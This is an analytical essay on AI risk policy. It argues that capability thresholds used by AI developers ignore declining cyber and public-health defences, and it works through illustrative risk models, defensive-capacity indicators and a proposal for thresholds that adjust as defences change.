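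These numbers are much less certain than the method. The human experts disagreed widely about quantities such as the number of attackers, and they disagreed more about harder tasks. The language models usually predicted smaller increases than the human experts and were more confident, especially about very capable AI. Murray and colleagues advise against using the exact figures for decisions. They published the figures so that experts can see exactly where they disagree, which is hard with a label such as "High".

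These models have no separate factor for defence. A strong defence lowers the estimated chance of success and quick recovery lowers the estimated damage, but the estimates reflect only the defences and recovery that the experts pictured when they answered. Murray and colleagues describe the link from test scores to risk as "static", so a given score produces the same risk estimate in 2028 as in 2025, even if defences have changed.

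Assuming a fixed chance of success could bias the result in either direction. Suppose a model assumes that AI doubles the number of attempts from 1,000 to 2,000 and that the chance of success stays at 2%. It predicts 40 successful attacks. If defenders use AI to halve the chance of success, the true figure is 20 and the model has overstated the risk. If the extra attempts overload the defenders and the chance of success doubles to 4%, the true figure is 80 and the model has understated it. The same model could overstate the risk to a large technology company and understate the risk to a small town.

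This is a fault in the inputs, not the structure. Someone who knew how well defenders were doing could include that in the estimates of how likely an attack is to succeed and how much damage it would do. That would be much harder with a policy that has only a threshold.

### The case for capability thresholds

Developers still have good reasons to rely on thresholds, the simplest being that they can test a model before they release it. OpenAI tracks a risk only if it can measure abilities that closely follow the potential for harm, and the first warning about Astra came from tests that took days. Surveying every water utility that Astra might be used against would take far longer, and some answers would be out of date before the survey was finished.

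Testing early matters most when a release is permanent. As Kapoor and colleagues explain, a developer that publishes a model's weights cannot take back the copies. Defences that are strong at release may be weak two years later, so the developer cannot rely on the conditions it sees when it publishes.

Developers also control what happens when a model crosses a threshold. Anthropic can delay a model, restrict it or monitor how people use it, but it cannot hire a technician for a county waterworks. The company can keep a promise about its own products, and outsiders can check whether it has.

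Defences are also hard to observe. They are spread over many thousands of organisations. Some of these do not know their own weaknesses, and the rest have good reason to keep them secret, since a detailed public list of the worst-defended hospitals, for example, would be very useful to attackers.

Another argument for leaving defenders out is that a developer could use them as an excuse to relax its safeguards. It would have a commercial reason to conclude that society had become better protected. Google's case for moderate security around cyber models relies on defences that other people have yet to build, which shows how easily such reasoning can favour the developer. A threshold that ignores outside defences at least removes one judgement that the company might make too optimistically.

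Together these arguments justify testing models first and attaching safeguards to the results, but not treating every model below the threshold as safe. Defences can change even when they are hard to observe. A developer that cannot measure them could lower the threshold to allow for the uncertainty. In the single-barrier example, if the utility's defence might be anywhere from 10 to 12, a cautious threshold would be about 0.8 instead of 2.8. The drawback is that more models would need safeguards, and many of those would have done no harm. But keeping the threshold at 2.8 also relies on a guess, because it assumes that the defence is at the top of that range.

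A company might exaggerate how strong defences are as an excuse for weaker safeguards, but it has little commercial reason to exaggerate how weak they are, since that would mean more safeguards and later releases. It could therefore tighten its safeguards on rough evidence that defenders were struggling, and wait for much better evidence, preferably from outside the company, before relaxing them.

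Developers also control only their own models. Even if Anthropic, OpenAI and Google all applied their policies perfectly, a utility with a factory password would still be vulnerable to anyone using Artex with a DeepSeek model.

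## How can defensive capacity be measured?

Defenders are harder to test than AI models, but governments and researchers already measure parts of defensive capacity using four kinds of evidence. Inputs are the resources a defender has, such as staff, budgets and laws. Activity is the work it does, such as applying patches or inspecting waterworks. Tested performance is how well it copes with exercises or simulated attacks. Outcomes are what happens in real attacks and outbreaks, including how long defenders take to notice, how far the harm spreads and how long recovery takes.

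### What each kind of evidence can miss

Inputs such as money and staff are the easiest to count, and they make up most of the evidence about cuts at CISA and the CDC. But departments do not always receive the money a government announces, or spend it as intended. In 2021 the British government announced £1.6 billion for departments to spend on cyber security and outdated IT. According to the National Audit Office's *Government cyber resilience* (2025), a later review found that departments had received £1.3 billion, and some then shrank their security programmes to pay for other priorities. Staffing figures can also improve when an agency hires no one. If 33 of an agency's 100 posts are vacant and it abolishes 20 of the vacant ones, its vacancy rate falls from 33% to 16%.

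Activity figures show that people are working, but not whether the work protects anyone. Inspectors can double the number of waterworks they visit by halving the length of each visit, and a security team can fix more flaws by choosing the easy ones. The figures also mean little unless they are compared with the amount of work that needs doing.

Exercises and simulated attacks come closest to measuring capacity directly, and defenders can run them before a disaster happens. But they are much better at finding weak defences than at certifying strong ones. If a utility stops ten simulated attacks out of ten, its true failure rate could still be as high as 26%, at the 95% confidence level. To show that fewer than one attack in 10,000 would succeed, the limit in the earlier single-barrier example, it would have to stop about 30,000 independent simulated attacks in a row. Drills also usually involve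 one attack at a time, often with staff who know it is coming, so they may show little about how the same team would cope with a long queue of alerts.

Outcomes are the most important measure, but they become known late and depend partly on the attacker. A year without harm may mean that the defence is strong or that nobody attacked. After criminals attacked the British Library's systems in October 2023, the library put the direct extra cost at £600,000 by the following March. It was still rebuilding the systems in January 2025, and it told auditors that the final cost would be many times higher.

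Detection times can also mislead because they cover only detected intrusions. Suppose a team detects six intrusions in a year, after an average of two days each. The next year it detects six more just as quickly, and a better search also finds three that had each gone unnoticed for 100 days. The average rises from two days to about 35, even though the team has improved.

Inputs, activity and tests are useful for prediction only if defenders who score well on them do better when something goes wrong. Checking this requires many defenders to face the same threat at about the same time, which rarely happens, but COVID-19 made such a check possible for public health.

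### The index that ranked countries before COVID-19

The Global Health Security Index, published in October 2019, a few months before the COVID-19 pandemic, scored 195 countries from 0 to 100. Two American non-profit research groups produced it with the Economist Intelligence Unit, using public information to answer 140 questions about each country. The questions fall into six categories: preventing outbreaks, detecting them, responding to them, the health system, commitment to international norms, and wider political and economic risks. The overall score is a weighted average of the six category scores. Many questions are about whether a country has certain laws, plans or laboratories, so the index relies heavily on inputs.

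The United States ranked first, with a score of 83.5, and later reported more COVID-19 deaths than any other country. A single large country is weak evidence, but richer countries also did badly as a group. *Pandemic preparedness and COVID-19* (Bollyky, Hulland and colleagues, 2022), a study in The Lancet, reports that high-income and upper-middle-income countries had 48% of the world's population but 53% of its estimated COVID-19 deaths by the end of September 2021, despite vaccinating many more people.

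Bollyky and colleagues compared infections per person and the share of infected people who died across 177 countries and territories. They first adjusted for conditions that governments could do little about during the pandemic. For infections these included season, altitude and income, and for deaths they included age, income and existing illness. They then tested whether preparedness scores, health spending, hospital beds, type of government and trust could explain the remaining differences.

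Neither the index scores nor scores from WHO's preparedness reviews had a meaningful link with either outcome, and looking separately at detection, prevention and response did not reveal one. Burundi, the Philippines and the Dominican Republic all ranked low on preparedness but had low adjusted rates of infection and death.

Trust was a better predictor of infections, which were lower in countries where people trusted their government or each other. If the link is causal, raising trust in government to at least Denmark's level in every country would have prevented about 13% of the world's infections, and doing the same for trust in other people would have prevented about 40%. Among richer countries, those with more trust also vaccinated more of their population. People who trust each other may be more willing to follow rules that work only if others follow them too.

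These figures are weaker evidence than they look. Bollyky and colleagues tested each factor separately, and countries where people distrust each other also tend to have more inequality and corruption, so trust may be a proxy for something else. Trust also had no link with the share of infected people who died. Measures of government effectiveness, state fragility and electoral democracy had no significant link with infections or deaths, so general ratings of state capacity predicted pandemic outcomes no better than the health index.

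### Was that a fair test?

Defenders of the index reply that comparing death tolls is misleading, which is true of raw death tolls. Suppose a virus kills one in 1,000 infected people under 65 and one in 20 aged 65 or over. A country where 5% of infected people are in the older group loses about 3.5 people per 1,000 infections, while one where 20% are loses about 10.8, even if their hospitals are equally good. In the study, age explained 47% of the differences between countries in how deadly infection was.

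Differences in reporting distort the comparison in the same direction. If two countries suffer the same number of COVID-19 deaths, one that identifies 90% of them will report three times as many as one that identifies 30%. If good laboratories raise a country's score on an index, a higher score can therefore seem to predict *more* deaths.

Bollyky and colleagues adjusted for both problems and still found no link, so this reply weakens earlier, simpler comparisons more than it weakens theirs. But they had to use models to estimate true infections and deaths, and those estimates are least certain where records are poor. Adjusting for income may also have removed some of the benefit of preparedness, because richer countries tend to be better prepared. Because they tested so many factors, they set a strict standard of proof. With 177 countries, a factor would have to explain roughly 5% of the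 variation to meet it, so a modest benefit could have gone unnoticed. Other reasonable adjustments could also give a different answer.

The other reply, which Bollyky and colleagues accept, is that the index was meant to show governments what they lacked, not to predict deaths. WHO's reviews helped more than 60 countries write national plans. A laboratory that was little help against COVID-19 might be essential against another disease.

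This is a good defence of the index as a checklist, but it also means that a high score doesn't prove a country could contain an outbreak. The index may measure a country's capabilities fairly well and still not measure whether its leaders will use them. A government that ignores its excellent laboratories may do worse than one that acts on the results from adequate ones.

### Britain's audit of its own systems

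The British government has tried the more direct approach of examining individual computer systems. Until 2023 it mostly asked departments to assess themselves, and from their answers it estimated that 25% of government organisations met its minimum standards in 2022. It then introduced GovAssure, under which each department picks some of the systems behind its essential services and agrees a target for each with the Cabinet Office. The department rates the systems against a framework from the NCSC, an independent assessor reviews the rating and the evidence for it, and the department agrees a plan to fix the worst problems.

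The National Audit Office's report draws on the first year of GovAssure, in which 35 organisations rated 72 systems and independent assessors reviewed 58 of them. The office did not test any systems itself. The assessors found that departments had largely overestimated their resilience, and the weaker departments did so most. Several basic controls were poor across government, including keeping track of equipment, monitoring for intruders and planning a response.

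The pattern of overestimation matters because attackers look for the weakest target. Suppose a strong department deserves 80 out of 100 and gives itself 85, while a weak one deserves 30 and gives itself 60. The gap between them then appears to be 25 points instead of 50, and the department most in need of help looks almost acceptable.

The audit also examined staffing. In several departments, more than half of the cyber security posts were vacant in 2023–24, and 70% of the specialists who design secure systems were temporary staff. Vacancies help explain why known problems stay unfixed. The audit was also delayed because some departments submitted their assessments late, owing to staff shortages or cyber incidents. Any survey with a fixed deadline may therefore miss organisations that are short-staffed or handling an incident, whose answers matter most.

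GovAssure still leaves large gaps. Departments chose which systems to assess, most chose between one and three, and the Cabinet Office did not know how many critical systems existed. GovAssure excluded outdated systems, of which there are at least 228, because many of the controls would not apply to them, though they are probably the most vulnerable. The assessors also reviewed evidence rather than testing systems by attacking them. The NCSC offers to help departments rehearse their response to an attack, but few accept.

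Later reports describe some progress. A ministerial statement to the UK Parliament in January 2026 described GovAssure as entering its third year. Poireault (2026), in *UK Government Shifts to Service-Led Cyber Governance After Audit*, reports that Breandán Knowlton-Hung, a senior civil service security official, said in September that scores were rising each year but not fast enough to match the threat. A central service now scans thousands of public bodies for about 1,000 types of weakness visible from the internet, and reports each problem to the people who can fix it. Knowlton-Hung said the service had cut the median time to fix flaws involving internet domains from about 50 days to eight.

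That is an impressive change, and a scanner's results do not depend on departments' self-assessments. But a scanner detects only what is visible from outside, and the median can be low even when many flaws stay open for a long time. If organisations fix 51% of flaws within eight days and leave the other 49% open for a year, the median is still at most eight days.

It would be even more useful to know whether departments with higher GovAssure scores suffer fewer or milder attacks. The data for this comparison were not public in October 2025, when the National Audit Office's *Cyber security and resilience* (2025) noted that the NCSC had published no unified statistics on cyber threats to the public sector. Progress on the government's wider digital plan may also be hard to judge. *Rewiring the state* (2026), from Parliament's Science, Innovation and Technology Committee, criticised the plan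 for having no overall measures of success.

### Response capacity as a risk of its own

Thapa, Baruwal Chhetri and colleagues (2026) reviewed research on AI and critical infrastructure for CSIRO, Australia's national science agency. Their paper, *SoK* ("systematization of knowledge"), divides the risk from AI into five parts: new capabilities for attackers and defenders, ways into a system, the spread of failures, loss of human control, and response capacity. Response capacity is an organisation's ability to detect a failure, contain it and recover. The review identifies four limits on it: too few skilled staff, immature tools, rules that lag behind the technology, and slow adoption of AI by defenders.

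Thapa and colleagues argue that weak response capacity makes the other four parts worse. For example, an organisation that keeps no list of the AI tools its staff use cannot tell which ones an attacker might have tampered with. Response capacity therefore helps prevent incidents as well as clean up after them.

The review does not score any organisation or country, and it supports this argument by reading the literature rather than by measuring defensive capacity. The researchers sorted 226 sources using 50 questions, ten for each part of the risk. They placed 157 sources under new capabilities and only 35 under response capacity, with some sources counted under several headings. They caution that these counts show how much people have written about a subject, not how often it causes incidents or how important it is. The counts suggest that researchers have paid much more attention to what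 AI can do than to whether anyone could respond, although the choice of search terms may have affected the counts.

The review's most practical suggestion is to measure the total time from the start of an incident to its containment. Suppose software raises an alert after one minute, but nobody reads it for six hours. An analyst takes two hours to confirm it, a manager takes three to approve a shutdown, and an engineer needs one to carry it out. Containment has taken just over 12 hours, and a test of the software alone would measure only the first minute. Doubling the software's speed would save 30 seconds, while letting the night shift disconnect a machine without approval would save three hours.

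### Choosing indicators and deciding what to publish

Each kind of evidence has different faults, so combining them makes it harder for a failing defender to appear capable. For example, an agency can improve its staffing figures by abolishing vacant posts, but this will not improve its performance in a surprise drill.

Publishing the results lets outsiders check them, but may also guide attackers. The UK Government's *GovAssure Independent Assurance Review Report (IARR)* (2026), a sample assessment, is marked "OFFICIAL-SENSITIVE" and includes a table of risks and recommendations. A real report would save an attacker a lot of work. The National Audit Office instead published which controls were weak across government without linking them to particular departments. This showed Parliament the problem without giving attackers much help in choosing a target. Secrecy also protects less than it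 used to, because attackers can scan for anything visible from the internet.

The example indicators below cover all four kinds of evidence. Their entries on gaming and publication are judgements, not research findings. The political indicators are the least tested.

| Field | Indicator | What it measures | How often updated | How someone could game it | Would publishing it help attackers? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
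| Cyber defence | Share of security posts held by permanent staff | Inputs | Quarterly, from payroll | Abolish vacant posts | Slightly, if it names organisations |
| Cyber defence | Median days to fix flaws visible from the internet | Activity | Daily, by automatic scan | Fix easy flaws and leave hard ones | Yes, if it names slow organisations |
| Cyber defence | Hours to contain a simulated attack | Tested performance | Yearly | Warn staff or choose an easy attack | Yes, if it reveals what worked |
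| Public health | Share of known contacts followed up | Activity | Weekly in an outbreak | List fewer contacts | Little |
| Public health | Days from first case to detection | Outcome | After each outbreak | Avoid looking for earlier cases | Little, if published afterwards |
| Public health | Share of people who say most people can be trusted | Willingness to cooperate, an input | Every few years, by survey | Hard to game, but people may not answer honestly | Slightly, by showing where false rumours might work |
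| Political institutions | Share of senior officials whom leaders can dismiss without cause | Legal protection for refusing orders, an input | When laws or posts change | Force people out by other means | Yes, if it shows which offices are easiest to capture |
| Political institutions | Share of court rulings against the government that it obeys on time | Outcome | Yearly, if someone compiles it | Appoint friendly judges, so that fewer rulings go against it | Little |

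## How can a risk model include declining defences?

A risk model can use indicators of defensive capacity as inputs, as it already uses AI test scores, so that the estimated risk rises when defences weaken. Few models do this yet. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026), which drew on a workshop with 22 experts, describes most current models as snapshots of a likely attack against "an assumed defender posture". SaferAI's cyber models have this limitation too.

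### Six steps

The procedure below adapts SaferAI's method from *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (Murray, Barrett and colleagues, 2025) to give each defence a separate estimate and a trend.

1. Fix the harm and the period. "A serious cyberattack" is too vague to estimate. California's SB-53 concerns events that cause more than 50 deaths or over $1 billion in damage, and a modeller could ask how likely one is in the next three years.
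2. List the defences an attack must get past, including those that limit the damage afterwards. For ransomware at a hospital, these might be log-in checks, staff who watch for intruders, barriers inside the network, and backups.
3. Estimate the present capacity and trend of each defence, using measurements from at least two dates.
4. Add AI's effect on attackers and, separately, its effect on defenders.
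5. Look for causes that several of the estimates share.
6. Vary the assumptions and see which conclusions survive.

The third step is the least familiar, but some of the data already exist. *Dynamic Attack Surfaces* (Cosandal, Etcibasi and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier work that reconstructed an organisation's patching capacity and effective workforce from the dates on which people found and fixed flaws. An outsider with those dates would not need to rely on the organisation's own account of its staffing.

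The model also needs maintenance. Jackson and colleagues' workshop participants wanted modellers to record every assumption with the evidence for it, and to update the model whenever something important changes, not only on fixed dates. Their examples of such changes include a much more capable AI model and a new kind of attack. A large staff cut or the lapse of an information-sharing law should also prompt an update.

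### What AI and weaker defences do together

In an invented example, 50 criminal groups each make 20 attempts a year to break into a country's hospitals. One attempt in 100 succeeds, and each success costs $5 million, so the expected damage is 50 × 20 × 0.01 × $5 million, or $50 million a year.

AI then multiplies both the number of attempts and the chance of success by 1.5. Meanwhile the hospitals lose security staff, which multiplies the chance of success by 1.6. They also recover more slowly, which multiplies the damage per success by 1.4.

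| | Defences as before | Weaker defences |
|---|---|---|
| Without AI | $50 million | $112 million |
| With AI | $112.5 million | $252 million |

AI alone adds $62.5 million and weaker defences alone add $62 million, a total of $124.5 million, but together they add $202 million. The remaining $77.5 million arises because the extra attempts meet weaker defences, and the damage from each extra success takes longer to repair.

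This makes blame hard to divide. The AI developer can truthfully say that the damage would be about $140 million lower if the hospitals had kept their staff, and the health minister can say the same about the change in AI. They cannot each be responsible for $140 million, because the total increase is $202 million. Assigning blame in the order the changes happened does not help much, because whichever came second gets most of it. A common compromise from game theory, the Shapley value, averages over the possible orders and gives each side about $101 million. That is a reasonable way to split a bill, but it does not account for who could have foreseen the harm or had a duty to prevent it.

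Choosing what to fix is easier, because it depends only on what each repair would save from now on:

| Reversing one change | Saving per year |
|---|---|
| AI's extra attempts | $84 million |
| AI's better chance of success | $84 million |
| The lost security staff | $94.5 million |
| The slower recovery | $72 million |

The savings add up to $334.5 million, more than the whole increase, so a budget case should not add them. If faster recovery costs $10 million a year and rehiring the staff costs $60 million, faster recovery is the better first purchase, even though it saves less in total. Once the hospitals have bought it, rehiring saves only $67.5 million, slightly more than it costs.

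The shared $77.5 million exists only because the effects multiply. If AI instead gave criminals a separate route that the hospitals' staff had never guarded, the increases would add up, and the total would be $174.5 million. Multiplying also fails when attacks already succeed often. A 50% chance of success multiplied by 1.5 and 1.6 would be 120%, so a modeller has to use odds instead, as the earlier success curve does.

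Defenders have AI too. Suppose an AI tool cuts an attack's chance of success by a third, but only half the hospitals have anyone to run it. If attackers keep spreading their attempts evenly, the damage falls from $252 million to $210 million. If they learn to avoid the protected half, the damage returns to $252 million.

### Causes that several factors share

In the example, losing staff raised both the chance of success and the cost of recovery, and the model multiplied the two averages. But some hospitals lose more staff than others. Suppose half of them lost nobody, while at the other half an attack was 2.2 times as likely to succeed and recovery cost 1.8 times as much. The averages are still 1.6 and 1.4, but the expected damage is now $279 million, because both increases occur at the same hospitals. If attackers target only those hospitals, the expected damage is $446 million.

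Nagaraj and Lee find a larger effect in a simulation of a single AI agent that handles customers' requests. They estimate the chance that the agent does something harmful, how severe the harm is, and how far it reaches. An attack on the agent raises all three at once, so the expected loss is 2.1 times the product of their separate averages. Attacks trigger harm in only 3% of the simulated sessions but account for 98% of the worst 1% of sessions.

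A modeller can't estimate every such link, since going from five quantities to ten raises the number of pairs that might be related from ten to 45. Jackson and colleagues report that most current models assume there are no links at all. They see this as an argument for small models. For defences, it probably makes sense to start with the few causes that could affect all of them at once, such as a shared supplier, a shared budget or one overworked technician.

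### When attackers and defenders change together

The $252 million figure covers a single year. To look further ahead, a modeller has to specify how attackers and defenders respond to each other, which a few researchers have begun to do for software flaws.

*A Queueing-Theoretic Framework for Dynamic Attack Surfaces* (Yun, Etcibasi and colleagues, 2026) models flaws as a queue, in which each flaw waits until somebody patches or exploits it. As the queue grows, the same staff have to divide their time among more flaws, and attackers have more to choose from. The model closely matched records of more than 4,000 flaws in open-source software.

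One of their results is that AI can increase the harm even if it speeds up both sides equally. In the simplest case, 100 new flaws appear each month and attackers exploit 5% of them before anyone installs a fix. If flaws, attacks and repairs all happen twice as fast, attackers still exploit 5%, but this is now ten flaws a month instead of five. If patching capacity is limited, the number of exploited flaws can more than double.

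In their records, a few flaws also stay open far longer than the rest, so an overloaded period can leave an organisation exposed long afterwards. The timing of patching matters as well as the budget. In a simulation that replayed the records, a policy that learned when to put more effort into patching cut the average number of open flaws by over 90% without a larger total budget. Real maintainers could not shift their working hours so freely.

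Cosandal and colleagues add a growing crowd of attackers. In their main model, each attacker working on a flaw attracts others, and each leaves after exploiting it. The average number of exploits per flaw stays finite only if defenders meet both of these conditions:

rate of finding flaws > growth rate of attackers

spare patching capacity > growth rate of attackers

Spare capacity is the rate at which staff can patch flaws minus the rate at which new ones appear. An organisation loses control of the average if it fails either condition, so buying a faster patching tool helps little if it still finds its flaws too late. If a unit of speed costs the same for both tasks, the best plan is to make the two left-hand quantities equal.

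Equal improvement in attack and defence can break these conditions too. Suppose each attacker attracts 1.2 others a week and leaves at a rate of 0.5 a week, so the number of attackers grows at a rate of 0.7. Defenders find flaws at a rate of 1 a week, which is fast enough. AI then triples the rate at which attackers attract others, to 3.6, and the rate at which defenders find flaws, to 3. If attackers leave no faster than before, their number grows at a rate of 3.1, which is faster than defenders find flaws.

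An infinite average means that a few flaws stay open for an unusually long time and attract so many attackers that they account for most of the total. In practice, the number of attackers is limited. In a second version of the model, attackers gradually lose interest in a flaw, and the average stays finite.

### A tipping point that depends on the defender

Nagaraj and Lee, economists at the US Federal Reserve, model the contest over a longer period. They follow two quantities: the attackers' capability, a, and the defender's stock of prevention, P, which measures how many ways of causing a catastrophe the defender has closed off or made harder. With the values from their illustration, the equations are:

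change in a = a × (0.5 × exp(−P) − 0.1)

change in P = 0.3 − 0.5 × a

danger of catastrophe = a constant × a × exp(−P)

In the first equation, attackers' capability would grow by 50% each period, but prevention slows this growth because attackers gain less from skills they cannot use. Attackers also lose 10% of their capability each period as old skills go out of date. In the second equation, the defender adds 0.3 units of prevention per period. Attackers undo some of it by finding new ways to cause harm, and more capable attackers undo more. In the third, the danger rises with capability and falls with prevention.

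Attackers' capability, a, and prevention, P, balance when a is 0.6 and P is about 1.61, but the balance is unstable. If prevention starts at 1.61 and attackers' capability starts slightly below 0.6, prevention grows, their capability shrinks, and the danger fades. If their capability starts slightly above 0.6, prevention falls to zero and the danger keeps rising.

The tipping point of 0.6 is the defender's output divided by the rate at which capability opens new ways to cause harm (0.3 / 0.5). If budget cuts halve the defender's output, an absolute decline, the tipping point falls to 0.3. An attacker with a capability of 0.4, who would have lost before the cuts, now wins. The tipping point also falls to 0.3 in a relative decline where the defender's output is unchanged but each unit of capability opens twice as many ways to cause harm.

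Nagaraj and Lee's model is perhaps the clearest mathematical statement of how defences can set the threshold for catastrophe, but its numbers are illustrative, so it is not evidence about any real country. Its defender works at a constant rate, has no AI capability that grows over time, and does not respond when attacks increase. Real governments often spend more after a bad year, which could stop the decline in defences.

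*The Adversarial Discount* (2026) describes a game in which the attacker and defender adjust to each other. When AI erodes defences only slightly, a reasonably capable defender makes AI attacks unprofitable, and the attacker stops investing in them. Strengthening a weak defence can at first make AI more valuable to the attacker, because AI then has more defence to erode, and the benefit comes only once the defence is strong enough. A modeller who assumed that every improvement deters attackers would miss this.

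### Harm that nobody can undo

Nagaraj and Lee also distinguish reversible harm, such as locked files that a hospital restores from a backup, from irreversible harm, such as a leaked database or a payment that no bank can recall. Quick detection and repair limit reversible harm. They argue that only prevention works against irreversible harm, because the damage is done by the time anyone notices.

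In the hospital example, suppose $4 million of each $5 million loss comes from locked systems and lost work, which the hospital can put right, and $1 million comes from leaked records, which it cannot. Slower recovery raises the reversible part to $6 million and leaves the irreversible part unchanged, for a total of $7 million, the same 1.4-fold rise as before. With AI and weaker defences, 36 attacks succeed each year, so even instant, free recovery would leave $36 million a year of irreversible damage, which only fewer successful attacks could reduce.

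A single dollar total can hide this, and so can the chosen exchange rate between money, privacy and lives. Reporting reversible losses, irreversible losses and deaths separately is safer.

Nagaraj and Lee argue less convincingly against detection than for separating the harms. They assume that no reviewer can stop an irreversible action before it happens. This assumption fits an automated payment that takes a fraction of a second, but it fits a break-in badly if the intruder needs three days to reach the hospital's records, because detection on the first day prevents the leak.

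They also treat detection as a recurring cost and removing a dangerous option as a one-time cost. In their illustration, future costs count for 10% less each year. Keeping detection on par with attackers then costs 5 units in total if attackers never improve, 10 if they improve by 5% a year, and 50 if they improve by 9%. At 10% or more, no finite budget is enough. Removing the option costs 2 units regardless of how fast attackers improve.

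The result assumes that detection never gets cheaper. If AI also cut the price of detection by 4% a year, the 50 units would fall to 10. AI capabilities may well improve faster than 10% a year, but that alone would not make detection hopeless. Removing an option is not always possible either, since a hospital, for example, cannot stop keeping records.

### A threshold that moves with the defences

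A developer or regulator could use such a model to adjust a capability threshold when defences change. Here is one sample rule, based on the earlier utility with a defence of 12, which could tolerate attackers with an ability of up to 2.8:

new threshold = 2.8 − ln(S × R)

S is the factor by which the odds of success have risen in simulated attacks that use the same tools every year, and R is the factor by which the cost of recovering from an attack has risen. The logarithm converts a change in odds into points on the earlier ability scale. If S is 1.6 and R is 1.4, as in the hospital example, the threshold falls by 0.8 points, to 2.0. A new AI model that raises attackers' ability to 2.3 would have been below the old threshold but now needs stronger safeguards.

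To apply the rule, an independent body could run the simulated attacks each year, without warning, on a random sample of utilities. If the results worsened, the threshold would fall immediately, and developers would have 90 days to add safeguards. The threshold would rise again only after two years of better results, and never above 2.8 unless the regulator publicly reset it.

Measuring S takes many tests. If simulated attackers succeed 20% of the time one year and 29% the next, their odds of success have risen by a factor of about 1.6. Distinguishing that rise from chance at the usual 95% standard takes about 180 tests in each year. The president's budget request would leave CISA with about 160 penetration tests a year for the whole country, slightly too few even if every organisation were alike. The rule also assumes, though nobody has checked, that a defence that weakens against attackers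 who succeed one time in five weakens equally against those who succeed one time in 10,000.

Jackson and colleagues describe a more flexible approach that uses a Bayesian network, a diagram in which the probability of each event depends on the events that lead to it. The diagram can include defences, so the chance of crossing a harm threshold changes when one weakens. But the standard version cannot contain loops, such as attacks that exhaust staff, who then miss more attacks. It also requires many probability estimates, with 32 for an event that has five yes-or-no causes and 1,024 for an event that has ten.

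### Numbers that look more certain than they are

The threshold of 2.0 and the loss of $252 million both come from guesses. If AI's two multipliers and the effect of lost staff could each be anywhere from 1.2 to 2, and the effect of slower recovery anywhere from 1.1 to 1.8, the yearly damage could be anywhere from $95 million to $720 million. Adding detail to the model would not necessarily narrow that range. Participants in Jackson and colleagues' workshop warned that very detailed models can give a false sense of accuracy when the data are poor.

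A rough model may still be good enough for choosing between repairs. Jackson and colleagues note that two models can give different totals for the damage and still rank the same measure first. In the hospital example, though, even the ranking is uncertain. Rehiring staff saves more than faster recovery if both multipliers are at the low end of their ranges or both at the high end, but faster recovery saves far more if the staff effect is 1.2 and the recovery effect is 1.8. Better data on those two numbers would therefore help more than a more elaborate model.

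Lohn (2026), in *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk*, suggests reporting ignorance explicitly instead of including it in a single probability. Lohn uses two measures, belief and plausibility. Belief is the strength of the evidence that something will happen, and plausibility is one minus the strength of the evidence that it will not. Ignorance is the difference between the two.

Applied to defences, the method shows how much is unknown, which a single probability hides. Suppose inspectors test 50 of a country's 100 waterworks, and 10 fail. The Belief that a randomly chosen waterworks would fail is 10%, because 10 of the 100 are known to be weak. The Plausibility is 60%, because only 40 are known to be sound. The probability would usually be estimated at 20%, the failure rate among those tested. The next year the inspectors lose most of their funding and test only ten waterworks, of which two fail.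 The estimated probability is still 20%, so a report that gave only that figure would show no change. Belief has fallen to 2% and Plausibility has risen to 92%, and the wider gap between them shows that fewer waterworks were tested.

This method has several rules for combining experts' views, and they can give different results. In Lohn's example, two experts put 15% and 20% on a catastrophe and the rest on no catastrophe. One rule gives the catastrophe a Plausibility of 4%, and another gives it 32%. Experts also have less practice with Belief and Plausibility than with probabilities. Lohn thinks ordinary probability often works well for cyber intrusions, which are common enough to produce statistics. A modeller could therefore use probabilities for the yearly number of intrusions, and Belief and Plausibility for a catastrophe that has never happened.

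### Counting the same harm twice

AI can weaken a defence by overloading it, so a model that treats "AI" and "weaker defences" as separate causes may count some harm twice. Suppose the experts who said that AI multiplies the chance of success by 1.5 were picturing today's overworked hospitals, and that overload accounts for a factor of 1.25 within that figure. AI's direct effect is then a factor of 1.2 (1.5 ÷ 1.25). If the 1.6 for weaker defences also includes the overload, the correct total is about $202 million, which makes the model's $252 million about $50 million too high.

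A risk model can include declining defences by estimating AI's effect on an attack against a specified defence, such as a hospital with last year's staff and number of alerts, and estimating the effect of overload separately. The modeller then has to decide what to attribute the overload to, which changes how blame is divided but not the total risk.

### Should developers pay for a government's cuts?

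Under the sample rule, a developer might have to restrict a model because a government had dismissed its security staff, even though the developer did nothing wrong and cannot rehire them. Governments might even cut more if they knew AI companies would have to compensate with stricter safeguards.

A threshold is meant to prevent harm, though this would be a strong objection to using it as a measure of guilt. Lorry drivers have to slow down on a road that the council has failed to repair, even though nobody blames them for the damage. Who pays for the extra safeguards is a separate question, and a government could pay part of the cost when its own cuts triggered the change. Publishing the reason for each change would also show voters the effects of the cuts.

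Developers need some predictability. The notice period and a yearly limit on changes to the threshold would help, although the limit would also delay the response to a sudden collapse in defences. Adjusting the threshold later doesn't help if anyone can download the model's weights, so the developer of such a model would have to set the threshold for the weakest defences it could reasonably expect during the years people will use the model.

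### Promises of better defence

The greater danger is that a moving threshold rises because a developer cites a new government programme or its own offer of free security tools. The sample rule therefore counts only results from surprise tests, not money, plans or announcements.

A regulator could use Lohn's two measures to decide when to change the threshold. It would tighten the threshold if the Plausibility that defences have weakened is high, but relax it only if the Belief that they have improved is high. In the waterworks example, the 50 untested sites would count as possible failures until somebody tested them, which would give both developers and utilities a reason to want more inspections.

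Jackson and colleagues similarly suggest that setting thresholds may require cautious, upper-end estimates, while rougher ones may be enough for choosing between repairs. They also warn that an organisation should not sell services to a developer and later audit it. In one arrangement from their workshop, developers build the basic risk model and outside evaluators, who have their own information, challenge it.

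## Should society limit AI capabilities or rebuild its defences?

When defences weaken, a government can hold AI back until the defences recover, or repair them while AI spreads. Most people in this debate want some of both but disagree about which should come first. A decline in defences makes either course harder, because it leaves society less able to cope with AI that has spread and weakens the agencies that would have to enforce a limit.

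### Five steps from a capability to its damage

Bernardi and colleagues divide the path to harm into five steps. A developer builds a capability, it spreads, somebody uses it dangerously, that use does some first harm, and the first harm leads to wider damage. Limits on AI act on the first two steps. Measures at the later steps, which they call adaptation, avoid the dangerous use, defend against the first harm or remedy the damage:

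| Type of measure | Emails that trick staff into giving up passwords | An attack on a power grid |
|---|---|---|
| Limit the capability or its spread | Train models to refuse to write them | Release the most capable models in stages |
| Avoid the dangerous use | Make staff names and addresses harder to find | Agree with other countries to prosecute attackers |
| Defend against the first harm | Teach staff to recognise such emails | Use AI to find and fix flaws first |
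| Remedy the damage | Plant false documents, so a thief can't trust the stolen ones | Keep backup power in hospitals and rehearse restarting the grid |

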